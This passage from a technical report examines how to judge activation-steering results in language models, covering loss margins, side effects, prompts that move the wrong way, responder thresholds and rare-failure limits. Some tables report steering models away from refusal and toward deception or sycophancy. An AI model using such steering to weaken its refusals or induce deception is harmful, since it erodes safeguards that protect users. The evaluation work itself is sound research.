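Keeping losses within the budget on three benchmarks didn't prevent losses elsewhere. Under the 3-point settings, accuracy on 64 grade-school math problems from GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 intervals showed a decrease, and the other 42 included zero, so someone who tested a single setting would usually have reported no significant drop. Losses tended to grow with steering strength, so a few strong settings may account for much of the average, and some of the other 42 settings may have lost nothing, though it is hard to tell which with only 64 questions.

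Results in free text were uneven too. A judge model rated replies to 24 prompts per behavior from 0 to 4.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. The scores also leave out the most obvious side effect, replies that don't end. On Llama 3.1, steering away from refusal produced replies that were still running after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts, and steering toward hallucination did so on 5. Raj removed those prompts before judging, which makes the comparison cleaner, but a user would count such a reply as a failure.

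### What a minimum gain would demand

Raj sets a margin for loss but requires only that the gain exceed zero. A vector can therefore succeed if it raises the probability of the matching answer by one point, even if accuracy falls by more than that. The gain and the loss are also measured in different units. A 3-point loss of accuracy means three more wrong answers in 100, while a 3-point gain in average probability may not change any answer.

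A minimum gain of 0.05 or 0.10 would make the two requirements more alike. The lower end of the 95% interval would then have to be above the minimum. The table assumes that changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is within the range that Raj's published intervals imply.

| Test questions | Observed gain needed to show more than 0 | More than 0.05 | More than 0.10 |
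|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (corrigibility) | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.148 |
| 300 (sycophancy, hallucination) | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.123 |

The mean gain over the 109 settings passes both minimums, because its interval starts at 0.105. By model, the mean was 0.168 on Llama 2 and 0.163 on Mistral, but 0.088 on Llama 3.1 and 0.081 on Qwen, so at least some settings on the last two models fall short of 0.10. Raj doesn't tabulate the gain for each setting, so readers can't count how many would still pass. The survival rates of 37.5%, 72.7% and 76.8% are only upper limits, since a stricter rule can't pass more of the same settings.

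Raj tabulates 40 gains from follow-up tests. For sycophancy, each vector was built from questions about either politics or language-processing research, then tested on both subjects. For hallucination, the original vectors were tested on TruthfulQA.

| Follow-up test | Gains tested | Clearly above 0 | Clearly above 0.05 | Clearly above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, same subject | 16 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
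| Sycophancy, other subject | 16 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Hallucination, TruthfulQA | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Under the usual rule, 25 of the 40 succeed. With a minimum of 0.05, only 5 succeed, 21 are clearly too small and 14 are undecided. With a minimum of 0.10, 1 succeeds, 34 are too small and 5 are undecided. Most of these tests are harder than the main one, and they cover only two behaviors, so the proportions may differ across the 109 settings. But they show how much a success count can depend on setting the threshold at zero.

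### Moving the quality cut-off

Another way to limit losses is to exclude steering strengths that make the text too much worse. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, did this when they tested CCS, a method that removes from a steering vector the parts it shares with other concepts. On tests of personality and emotion, they reported the largest effect among steering strengths at which a judge rated both fluency and relevance to the task at least 85 out of 100. They acknowledge that the cut-off of 85 is arbitrary, and they repeated the analysis with others. The table gives the average increase over the unsteered model for CCS and two of its rivals.

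| Test | Method | Cut-off 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | CCS | 33% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Personality | Linear-AcT | 24% | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Emotion | CCS | 340% | 331% | 321% | 276% |
| Emotion | PCA | 292% | 274% | 249% | 201% |

On emotion, CCS leads at every cut-off. On personality, it leads up to 85 and then falls behind Linear-AcT, which changes the text less. The comparison at 90 isn't quite fair, because on one model no Linear-AcT strength met the cut-off for one of the five traits, and the method's average leaves that trait out. Two methods that barely steer also gained two points between 85 and 90, which suggests that the missing trait explains only part of Linear-AcT's eight-point lead. A better rule would count such a trait as unsteered, much as Raj's procedure falls back on a multiplier of zero.

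The cut-off matters even more on AxBench concepts. With no cut-off, CCS raised the combined score by 404%, and the best rival method raised it by 198%. When the judge's fluency and relevance ratings both had to reach 1.6 out of 2, the gains were 91% and 87%. Only 11 of the 50 concepts remained in that comparison, and none remained at 1.7, the equivalent of 85 out of 100. Percentages also make these gains look bigger than they are. The unsteered score was only about 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 2, so a 404% increase takes it to roughly 0.8.

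A team should set its minimum acceptable output quality according to how the product will be used. An application that publishes text unedited needs a higher minimum than a brainstorming tool, and the best method may be different for each.

### Side effects outside the usual tests

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed benchmarks cover only what their curators thought of, so they are poorly suited to finding unexpected changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviors, from empathy and humor to refusal and careful coding, and measured how steering each one affected all the others in three models. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they targeted, which left between 47 and 52 per model.

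The study tested steering at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four replies per prompt at each strength, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly always from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the vector-behavior pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most of these effects were small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the study could detect effects as small as 0.10 to 0.12. Far fewer side effects would count if the threshold were a change of more than half a point.

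| Model | Pairs with a significant side effect | Pairs with one above half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 11% |

These figures measure the change from steering against a behavior to steering toward it. Steering in only one direction from the unsteered model would produce about half of each change.

The 22 to 33 side effects also overlap. A single shift between elaborate and terse replies explains about 64% of the variation. If a vector makes replies longer, the judge will find more examples, more explanation and more unrequested suggestions, which are largely the same change.

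A margin of half a point is no better justified than one of 3 points of accuracy, and no single margin can suit all 67 behaviors. A rise of 0.6 in humor may be harmless, while a fall of 0.2 in refusing dangerous requests may not be. The judge's scores also need to be treated with caution, because when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviors without seeing those scores, only 4 met the researchers' preset standard for agreement.

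Some researchers check safety with less effort by measuring whether a steering vector points in a similar direction to the model's refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity didn't predict the effect on refusal. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.11, and their intervals excluded the moderate positive correlation required for the check to work. The intervals were too wide to show that the correlation was negligible, but the check can be rejected without showing that.

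### Facts the edit should have left alone

Researchers who edit models call the preservation of other facts locality, or specificity. The usual test on CounterFact uses a related question with the same true answer as the edited one. If an edit changes one person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT, the related question could be where someone else at the Illinois Institute of Technology works. The edit passes if the model still assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one.

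*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* identifies three problems with tests of edit locality. First, they compare the edited model with a reference answer instead of with its own behavior before the edit. On 2,000 ZsRE questions meant to test locality, an unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answer only 33% of the time. Second, a model can score well by completing a predictable phrase, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", whatever the question. Third, the tests reduce a gradual change to pass or fail.

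The researchers then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT while varying the strength of the term that protects other facts. They compared the usual scores with a simpler measure, the share of unrelated questions on which the model's most probable next token stayed the same. For ZsRE, the usual score is the share of answer tokens that match under teacher forcing.

| Protection of other facts | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, usual score | ZsRE, same top token |
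|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 100 times the standard | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| Standard | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| One hundredth of the standard | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Even a strict limit on acceptable loss is a poor safeguard if the score is insensitive to side effects. A team that allows a 2-point loss on the usual CounterFact score would accept the standard setting, which loses 1.6 points, even though the top token changed on almost a quarter of the questions. On ZsRE, the usual score rose even though the top token changed on more than half of the questions.

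The usual scores also gave ten editing methods nearly unrelated rankings on the two datasets. Rank agreement between the datasets, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.10 for the usual scores and 0.97 for the top-token measure. The paper also proposes comparing the five or ten most probable tokens before and after the edit. If four of the original top five remain, the overlap is 80%.

These measures are much more sensitive, but they don't show whether a change is bad. A model scores lower if its answer now begins with "Massachusetts" instead of "MIT", even though the answer is the same. It also scores lower if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The measures also look only at the first token of the answer. An overlap of 77% therefore has no obvious meaning as a margin. It is more useful for finding the questions where something changed, so that a judge can read the full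 answers and count how many got worse.

### One combined score or separate thresholds

Combining gain and loss in one score makes methods easy to rank, but it also fixes how much loss a given gain can offset. AxBench's harmonic mean gives the same score to a reply that only partly follows the user's request and to one that only partly reflects the steering, even though these are different failures for most products.

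In the human ratings that Xenos and colleagues collected for 296 replies, CCS had the best combined score, 1.01 against 0.50 for the next-best method. But raters found its replies less fluent than the unsteered ones on 33% of instructions and less relevant on 41%. A team could reasonably accept those losses, but it needs the separate fluency and relevance ratings to decide.

Separate thresholds keep the losses visible, but they have weaknesses. A good vector is more likely to fail at least one test as tests are added. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41% of the time, so the team needs more data for each. Separate averages can also hide that the replies that succeed on one measure are the ones that fail on another. Xenos and colleagues found that by the end of 20-turn conversations, 59% of Linear-AcT's replies contained the concept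 and 76% were at least somewhat fluent. Only 37% met both criteria, close to the 35% minimum those two figures allow.

When a reply has to meet several conditions, the best score is the share of replies that meet all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to interventions that remove language-specific information from a model's activations, which can raise its accuracy on math problems in many languages. The gains came mostly where the model had stopped answering in the question's language. When a reply had to be both correct and in the right language, the intervention with the highest accuracy lost its advantage and produced fewer acceptable answers.

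Such a joint rate can't cover abilities that never appear in the same reply as the target behavior, such as arithmetic when a steering vector is meant to reduce flattery. Those abilities need their own non-inferiority tests, with margins fixed in advance. A team can then use a combined score to choose among the interventions that pass every test. A bad weighting can do less harm at that stage because interventions with unacceptable losses have already been ruled out.

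## Average shift and the share of prompts that change

An intervention can pass all of these tests and still shift behavior in the wrong direction on many prompts, because most of the tests compare averages. An average gain of 10 points can come from a small increase on every prompt, or from large increases on some prompts and decreases on others.

### Two vectors with the same average

Suppose a model chooses between two answers on ten prompts, and a team tries two steering vectors. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the model chooses the answer the team wants.

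| Prompt | No steering | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21 | 67 |
| 2 | 20 | 31 | 70 |
| 3 | 28 | 38 | 73 |
| 4 | 33 | 43 | 73 |
| 5 | 38 | 49 | 23 |
| 6 | 44 | 54 | 84 |
| 7 | 55 | 64 | 20 |
| 8 | 62 | 72 | 32 |
| 9 | 70 | 81 | 30 |
| 10 | 78 | 87 | 68 |
| Mean | 44 | 54 | 54 |

Vector A raises every probability by 9 to 11 points. Vector B raises five of them by 40 to 55 points and lowers the other five by 10 to 40. If the model always gives the more probable answer, vector A changes one answer, on prompt 6. Vector B changes eight, five to the intended answer and three away from it.

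Testing the mean on more prompts wouldn't reveal the difference. The changes from vector B have a standard deviation of 39 points, so on 1,000 similar prompts the 95% interval for the mean would be about 7.6 to 12.4 points. Both vectors would easily pass a minimum-effect test with a threshold of 5 points.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 multiple-choice datasets with two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and examined the effect on each prompt as well as the mean. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the prompts, which they named "anti-steerable". On some datasets, such as the one for myopic reward, the effects on individual prompts formed two clusters instead of one.

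The answer format explained part of this. On one dataset the model was easier to steer when the intended answer was B, and on another when it was A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training examples, so balancing alone doesn't remove this bias.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the problem with two formulas. Let $m(x_i)$ be the logit difference for prompt $x_i$. The effect size for that prompt is

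$$\Delta m(x_i) = m_{\text{steered}}(x_i) - m_{\text{unsteered}}(x_i)$$

and the anti-steerable fraction is the share of the $n$ prompts on which it is negative:

$$P(\Delta m < 0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\Delta m(x_i) < 0\right]$$

They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets, and tested each vector on 500 prompts. For each dataset, they built vectors from seven types of training prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. The table combines their results with figures from the longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, for the six most steerable datasets.

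| Datasets | Mean effect (logits) | Prompts that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

A vector with no systematic effect would probably lower the score on about half of the prompts, so the fractions of 29% to 43% should be compared with 50% as well as with zero. A fall of 0.01 logits also counts the same as a fall of 5 logits in these fractions.

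If the effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the anti-steerable fraction depends only on the ratio $\mu/s$. A fraction of one third means the standard deviation is 2.3 times the mean. Lowering the multiplier would shrink both by about the same factor, so the vector would still push about a third of prompts the wrong way, though less far.

#### What predicts it

The follow-up found two properties of the training examples that predict which behaviors will be hard to steer. The first is how closely the activation differences that CAA averages align. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and the average represents few of them well. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones.

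The second is how far apart the activations for the two answers are along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Datasets where the two groups overlapped had smaller mean effects and more anti-steerable prompts.

A team can calculate both from the training activations before running any steering tests. But the evidence comes from one model and consists of correlations between datasets, so it doesn't show which prompts will go wrong or whether better agreement would fix the problem. Adding instructions and worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable.

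Datasets that were hard to steer with one type of vector were usually hard to steer with the others, but individual prompts were much less consistent. For some pairs of vectors, the prompts that responded well to one even tended to respond badly to the other. Teams therefore can't simply list the hard-to-steer prompts and leave them unsteered.

### Counting the prompts that change enough

Clinical researchers face the same problem when a drug helps some patients and harms others. One solution is responder analysis, which sets a threshold for each patient and reports the share who reach it. Trials for rheumatoid arthritis, for example, often count patients as responders if they improve by at least 20%, 50% or 70% on a standard measure, according to *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis*.

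A steering team can report the share of prompts that improve by at least a set threshold, and should also report the share that worsen by at least as much. With a threshold of 20 points in the ten-prompt example, no prompts improve or worsen by that much under vector A, while 50% improve and 30% worsen under vector B.

The choice of threshold can determine the result. Every prompt responds to vector A at a threshold of 9 points, but none does at 12. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* raises this objection about trials of Alzheimer's drugs, and adds that a single threshold is unlikely to suit every patient.

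Cutting a scale in two also throws information away, because a change of 19 points then counts the same as no change. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, gives an example where splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle, to about 56% at one standard deviation from the mean. A test on 500 prompts would then be roughly as informative as one on 220.

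Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, argue that the method also fails at its main purpose of establishing that an effect is large enough to matter. This can happen when the judge model is noisy. In the earlier example, noise alone gave the change in a single reply's score a standard deviation of 12.6 points. With a threshold of 10 points, 21% of prompts would then count as responders without any steering. A vector that added 3 points to every prompt's score, far less than the threshold, would raise the share to 29%.

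A team should therefore calculate the same shares for a second set of unsteered replies. It can also average several replies to each prompt or set the threshold above the minimal detectable change for one reply.

Snapinn and Jiang recommend assessing statistical significance and clinical relevance separately. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* advises researchers to analyze scores on their original scale and use responder shares to help interpret the result. For steering, researchers would test the mean as before, then publish the whole distribution of changes. A curve can conveniently show the share of prompts that changed by at least a given amount, for every possible threshold.

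#### A threshold of 0.2 logits

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) count steering as effective on a prompt if the logit difference moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction. They acknowledge that nobody has established how large a shift must be to change behavior meaningfully, and that the answer probably depends on the task. A shift of 0.2 is small, since it would move two equally likely answers to 55% and 45%.

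One method adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, but it did not change the model's behavior on about a quarter of prompts. Much larger multipliers changed the behavior on nearly all of these but made the text incoherent.

Even that count seems generous, because the headline figures use the best of ten vectors for each behavior, often one built for a different behavior. On questions about coordinating with other AIs, a corrigibility vector moved 76.6% of prompts in the intended direction, while the vector built for that behavior moved 44.8%. When each behavior was steered with its own vector, the average share of prompts that moved in the intended direction was below 60%.

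### From a shifted logit to a changed answer

A shift in the logit difference changes the model's preferred answer only if the difference changes sign. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, a prompt's logit difference could therefore move in the right or wrong direction without making the answer better or worse.

Researchers can count changed answers directly. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to use an external tool, calculates two flip rates, the share of tool-using replies that steering switches to no tool and the share of no-tool replies that it switches to using one. Each rate leaves out the replies that couldn't have changed in that direction.

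In the ten-prompt example, vector A corrects 1 of the 6 unwanted answers and spoils none of the 4 wanted ones. Vector B corrects 5 of the 6 but spoils 3 of the 4. Vector B mostly reverses the model's original answers, which is hard to infer from a mean gain of 10 points.

#### Few reversals, but many answers that stay put

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) also counted changes in both directions. They gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, two contradictory documents with each question and steered it toward one of them. They tested 100 questions with the documents in both orders, for a total of 200 cases.

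Without steering, the model answered from the second document in 103 cases. Steering toward that document switched 41 answers to it and 1 away from it. Steering toward the first document switched 35 answers to it and 1 away from it. A random vector left the balance almost unchanged. Reversals were very rare, but steering toward the second document switched only 42% of the 97 answers that could have switched to it.

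On a second model, Gemma 3 1B, steering switched 28 of 960 answers, 27 of them as intended, while a random vector switched 2 of 960. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.000001), yet 97% of answers still came from the same document as before steering. Assefa and Cho reasonably treat this as evidence that the steering direction plays a causal role, and they don't claim that it steers Gemma as well as it steers Qwen.

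They also tried to make Qwen tell users that the documents disagreed. They selected 109 cases in which the model had given a one-sided answer despite an instruction in the prompt to mention the disagreement. The most effective steering got it to do so in 46 of them. Because every case was a failure before steering, the test couldn't show how often the same steering would spoil a good reply.

### When an even push is the wrong result

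Vector A shifts every prompt by about the same amount, which is an advantage only if every prompt needs the same shift. In English, "some pets sleep in the sun" suggests that not all of them do. Other words carry a weaker suggestion. For example, people who hear that a drink is warm rarely conclude that it isn't hot. A model that interprets language as people do should preserve these differences.

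Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, tested steering on four open models, using 121 pairs of words such as "some" and "all". Cho added a vector to the model's internal representation of each sentence, then checked whether the result was more similar to the "not all" sentence or the "all" sentence. Steering every pair at the same strength made the "not all" reading much more common in all four models. But it also erased the original ordering of the word pairs, as the rank correlation between their scores before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05.

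Cho then gave each pair one of five strengths, according to how readily people draw the inference. The rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39, but the average rose less than it had with the method that erased the differences. Anyone who compared only the averages would have preferred that earlier method.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The five strengths came from research on human judgments, so Cho supplied part of the ordering that the graded method recovered. The "not all" reading was also rare before steering, so there was little variation to preserve. And the test measured similarity between representations, so the models' answers might not follow the same pattern.

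The problem is common, though. A less sycophantic model should contradict users who are wrong and still agree with users who are right. A steering vector that reduces agreement everywhere will do well on a test where the user is always wrong. The test therefore also needs prompts on which the behavior should stay the same, and a separate count of how many of those changed.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

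Some behaviors should almost never occur, such as recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. A steered model could pass every prompt in a test and still have a true failure rate well above zero.

If the failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

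Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect drug companies to use it for side effects not seen in a clinical trial.

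| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below these upper limits. A team that wants more certainty can replace the 0.05 with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 divided by the number of trials, or 1.5% after 300 trials.

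*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judge model catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials with no observed failures doubles from 1% to 2%. If the 300 trials consist of 60 scenarios in five wordings each, the limit could rise from 1% to as much as 5%, because the wordings of one scenario may all succeed or fail together.

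A test with no failures also doesn't prove that steering helped. A model that fails 0.5% of the time without steering has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To claim an improvement, the team needs to know the unsteered failure rate and run enough trials to rule out that the steered model still fails at that rate. When failures are so harmful that even a small reduction matters, this can take many thousands of trials.

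### What "control" requires

Claiming to control a behavior implies being able to predict what the model will do on the next prompt when the steering strength changes. A mean shift can't establish this, however far it exceeds the threshold. In the earlier sycophancy example, steering fixed 50 of the 200 sycophantic replies and made 20 of the other 300 sycophantic. The team can say that steering reduces sycophancy, but three quarters of the originally sycophantic replies remained sycophantic.

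Before claiming control, a team should set a minimum change for each prompt, a minimum share of prompts that must reach it, and a maximum share that may change by as much in the wrong direction. For a dangerous behavior, the team also needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The minimum share can be the share that the best available instruction achieves, since no method will work on every prompt and plain instructions also fail on some.

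A company that cares only about its total number of bad replies might accept vector B, which produces more correct answers than vector A. That makes sense if all errors are equally bad. But vector B gives wrong answers to the users who asked questions 7, 8 and 9, which the unsteered model would have answered correctly.

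## What claims of control become under explicit thresholds

Researchers use the word "control" for results ranging from a slight change in a score to a behavior they can set at will. The list below separates five claims that are often described this way. It is this report's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score responds | An unsteered baseline, and a change larger than repeat runs produce |
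| The response is specific to this vector | A larger change than many control vectors produce at equal size or equal disturbance |
| The behavior changes enough to matter | A score close to real use, and an interval entirely above a threshold fixed in advance |
| The change holds across prompts at acceptable cost | The share of prompts that move each way, more than one kind of prompt, and side effects within stated margins |
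| The behavior is under control | A required success rate on new prompts, at a strength chosen beforehand, with a limit on dangerous failures |

Which rows matter depends on the purpose of the intervention. A company that uses a steering vector to make its chatbot flatter users less may not care whether a random vector would have the same effect. A researcher who wants to know what a direction represents needs that comparison but may not need the last three rows.

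The right control also depends on the method. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steer at a fixed strength, but can steer well when the method learns a separate strength for each context. A fair comparison for such a method therefore needs to learn strengths for the control vector too.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) already sorts its steering results for five traits of an AI agent into three tiers of success and a fail. One measure was how much less the agent asked the user for help. Steering toward tool use reduced these requests by 0.60 standard deviations and was graded second tier, while steering toward persistence reduced them by 0.45 and failed. With 50 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.2 if the runs are independent, so the difference between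 the pass and the fail on this measure could be due to chance.

### Off-track replies at seven strengths

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied how Llama 3.3 70B responds to requests with a mild conflict of values. The model went off track on 42 of 100 requests, mostly by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for on-track replies from the average for off-track ones, then tested it on the other 50.

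The off-track rate was 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% as the steering strength increased from −12 to 12. Without steering the rate was 40%, so steering raised it by at most 46 points and lowered it by at most 40. The abstract reports the change as 0% to 86%, which compares the model steered in one direction with the model steered in the other.

Jalal-Kamali gives p-values only for the two extreme strengths. Those p-values match 20 and 23 replies changing as intended and none changing the other way. The table assumes that no replies changed the wrong way at the middle strengths either, which gives the narrowest possible intervals.

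| Strength | Off-track rate | Size of change (90% interval) | Threshold of 10 points | Threshold of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0% | 40 (29 to 51) | Large enough | Large enough |
| −6 | 4% | 36 (25 to 47) | Large enough | Large enough |
| −3 | 16% | 24 (14 to 34) | Large enough | Undecided |
| 3 | 50% | 10 (3 to 17) | Undecided | Too small |
| 6 | 60% | 20 (11 to 29) | Large enough, barely | Undecided |
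| 12 | 86% | 46 (34 to 58) | Large enough | Large enough |

Three strengths meet both thresholds. The result at −6 would hold even if as many replies as possible had changed in the wrong direction, because the interval would still start at 23 points. At 6, a single reply changing in the wrong direction would pull the lower limit below 10. At 3, even the claim that the score responds is weakly supported, since five changes in one direction have an exact p-value of 0.06.

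Testing more items would settle some of these cases but not all. If the true rise at a strength of 6 is 20 points, about 100 items would probably be enough to show that it exceeds 10 points. If the true fall at a strength of −3 is 24 points, showing that it exceeds 20 points would take about 700 items.

The thresholds of 10 and 20 points are only illustrations. A more meaningful reference is the rate for four of the other models in the study, which went off track on 0% to 5% of the same kind of request. Llama's rate would have to fall by about 35 points to reach 5%. At −6, Llama went off track in 2 of 50 replies. That 4% rate is low enough, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. Even at −12, with no off-track replies in 50, the true rate could be 6%.

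#### Specificity and cost

Jalal-Kamali also removed the vector's direction from the model's activations. The off-track rate fell from 44% to 14% across both halves of the requests, with each half tested using a direction built from the other. The 90% interval for the fall is about 22 to 38 points, which is above both thresholds. Removing a random direction lowered the rate by only two points, so the effect looks specific to the vector's direction.

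There was no random control for adding the vector, and the one for removal is a poor substitute. A random direction typically carries about one ninetieth of an activation's length in this model, so removing it changes the activation only slightly, whereas the strongest added vectors are about as long as the activation itself. Adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, which suggests that it does more than cause general damage, but random vectors at the same strengths would be a much better test.

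The effect was unusually consistent across prompts. Steering at −12 stopped all 20 off-track replies, and steering at 12 caused off-track replies to 23 of the 30 requests that had previously gotten on-track ones. But all 50 requests were of one kind. Jalal-Kamali describes the steered text as fluent and on-task but did not measure other abilities, and a model that never asks for clarification may guess when it should ask.

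A prompt might work as well as the intervention. When the request also specified a tone, such as excessive cheerfulness for a grieving friend, Llama never went off track in 100 replies. Many of those replies had other faults, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result is a reason to test a plain instruction to answer without asking questions. For now, the study supports a large effect on one kind of request, but doesn't establish whether the intervention gives control.

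### Stories with more social events

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered the events in stories that the open model OLMo 3.1 32B wrote from the prompt "Write a long story". A second language model listed each story's main events and labeled an event social if it changed a relationship or someone's social position. The steering vector came from a probe trained to predict whether the next event would be social. At each steering strength, the researchers compared 100 stories with the vector added, 100 with it subtracted, 100 with a random vector and 100 without steering.

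At the two highest strengths, 16 and 32, the random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, so the size of the intended effect depends on whether it is compared with no steering or with the random vector. The 90% intervals below are calculated from the published 95% intervals.

| Steering | Change from no steering (points) | Difference from random vector (points) |
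|---|---|---|
| Added, strength 16 | 17.1 up (13.2 to 21.1) | 23.7 up (19.6 to 27.8) |
| Subtracted, strength 16 | 24.4 down (20.6 to 28.2) | 17.8 down (14.3 to 21.2) |
| Added, strength 32 | 26.1 up (19.9 to 32.2) | 33.9 up (28.5 to 39.2) |
| Subtracted, strength 32 | 32.7 down (28.9 to 36.5) | 24.9 down (21.4 to 28.4) |

All eight effects clear a 10-point threshold. At 20 points, four clear it and four are undecided. Subtracting the vector at strength 16 clears 20 points when compared with no steering, but not when compared with the random vector. The comparison with no steering suits someone who wants fewer social events, because the stories change by that much whatever the cause. A researcher who claims that the direction itself matters needs the comparison with the random vector.

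That second comparison is weaker than its intervals make it look, because it uses only one random vector. The p-value for specificity therefore can't be lower than 0.5.

The opposite effects of adding and subtracting are better evidence, because general damage would tend to move the score the same way both times. The score did move the same way both times in a pilot on Gemma 4 31B. At strength 8, adding and subtracting both lowered the social share, and most stories degenerated. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story degenerated. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment after this pilot, so the OLMo results don't show how often the method works on a new model.

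#### One more event per story

The share of social events also makes the strongest setting look better than it is. Adding the vector at strength 16 raised the average number of social events from 3.6 to 4.6 per story. Doubling the strength raised the share by another nine points over its baseline, but the count only went from 3.7 to 4.8, so a writer who wants one more social event per story gains almost nothing from the higher setting. The share kept rising largely because the stories had fewer events overall, 6.6 instead of 9.1.

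Side effects increase with steering strength. At strength 32, the share of events that changed the physical world fell by 24.5 points, compared with 9.8 at strength 16. Seven of the 100 stories at strength 32 had no main events, and eight had disruptive repetition. Neither failure occurred at strength 16, so the true rate of each is probably below 3% at that setting. A team that tolerates a 5% rate of each failure could accept strength 16.

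The study supports the claim that steering changed one model's behavior enough to matter under a 10-point threshold. It used only one prompt, so it can't support a claim across prompts, and it had no human ratings of the steered stories.

### Fifty behaviors against a prompt

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. For prompting, they placed a short description of the role before the question. Suppose a team will replace a prompt with steering only if the score drops by at most five points.

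| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompted Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 | 2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 | 1.9 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

(A figure caption gives the prompted model as Llama 2 70B, but according to the text, it was the same model that was steered.) For the fifth kind, style and format, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than the prompt for capital letters.

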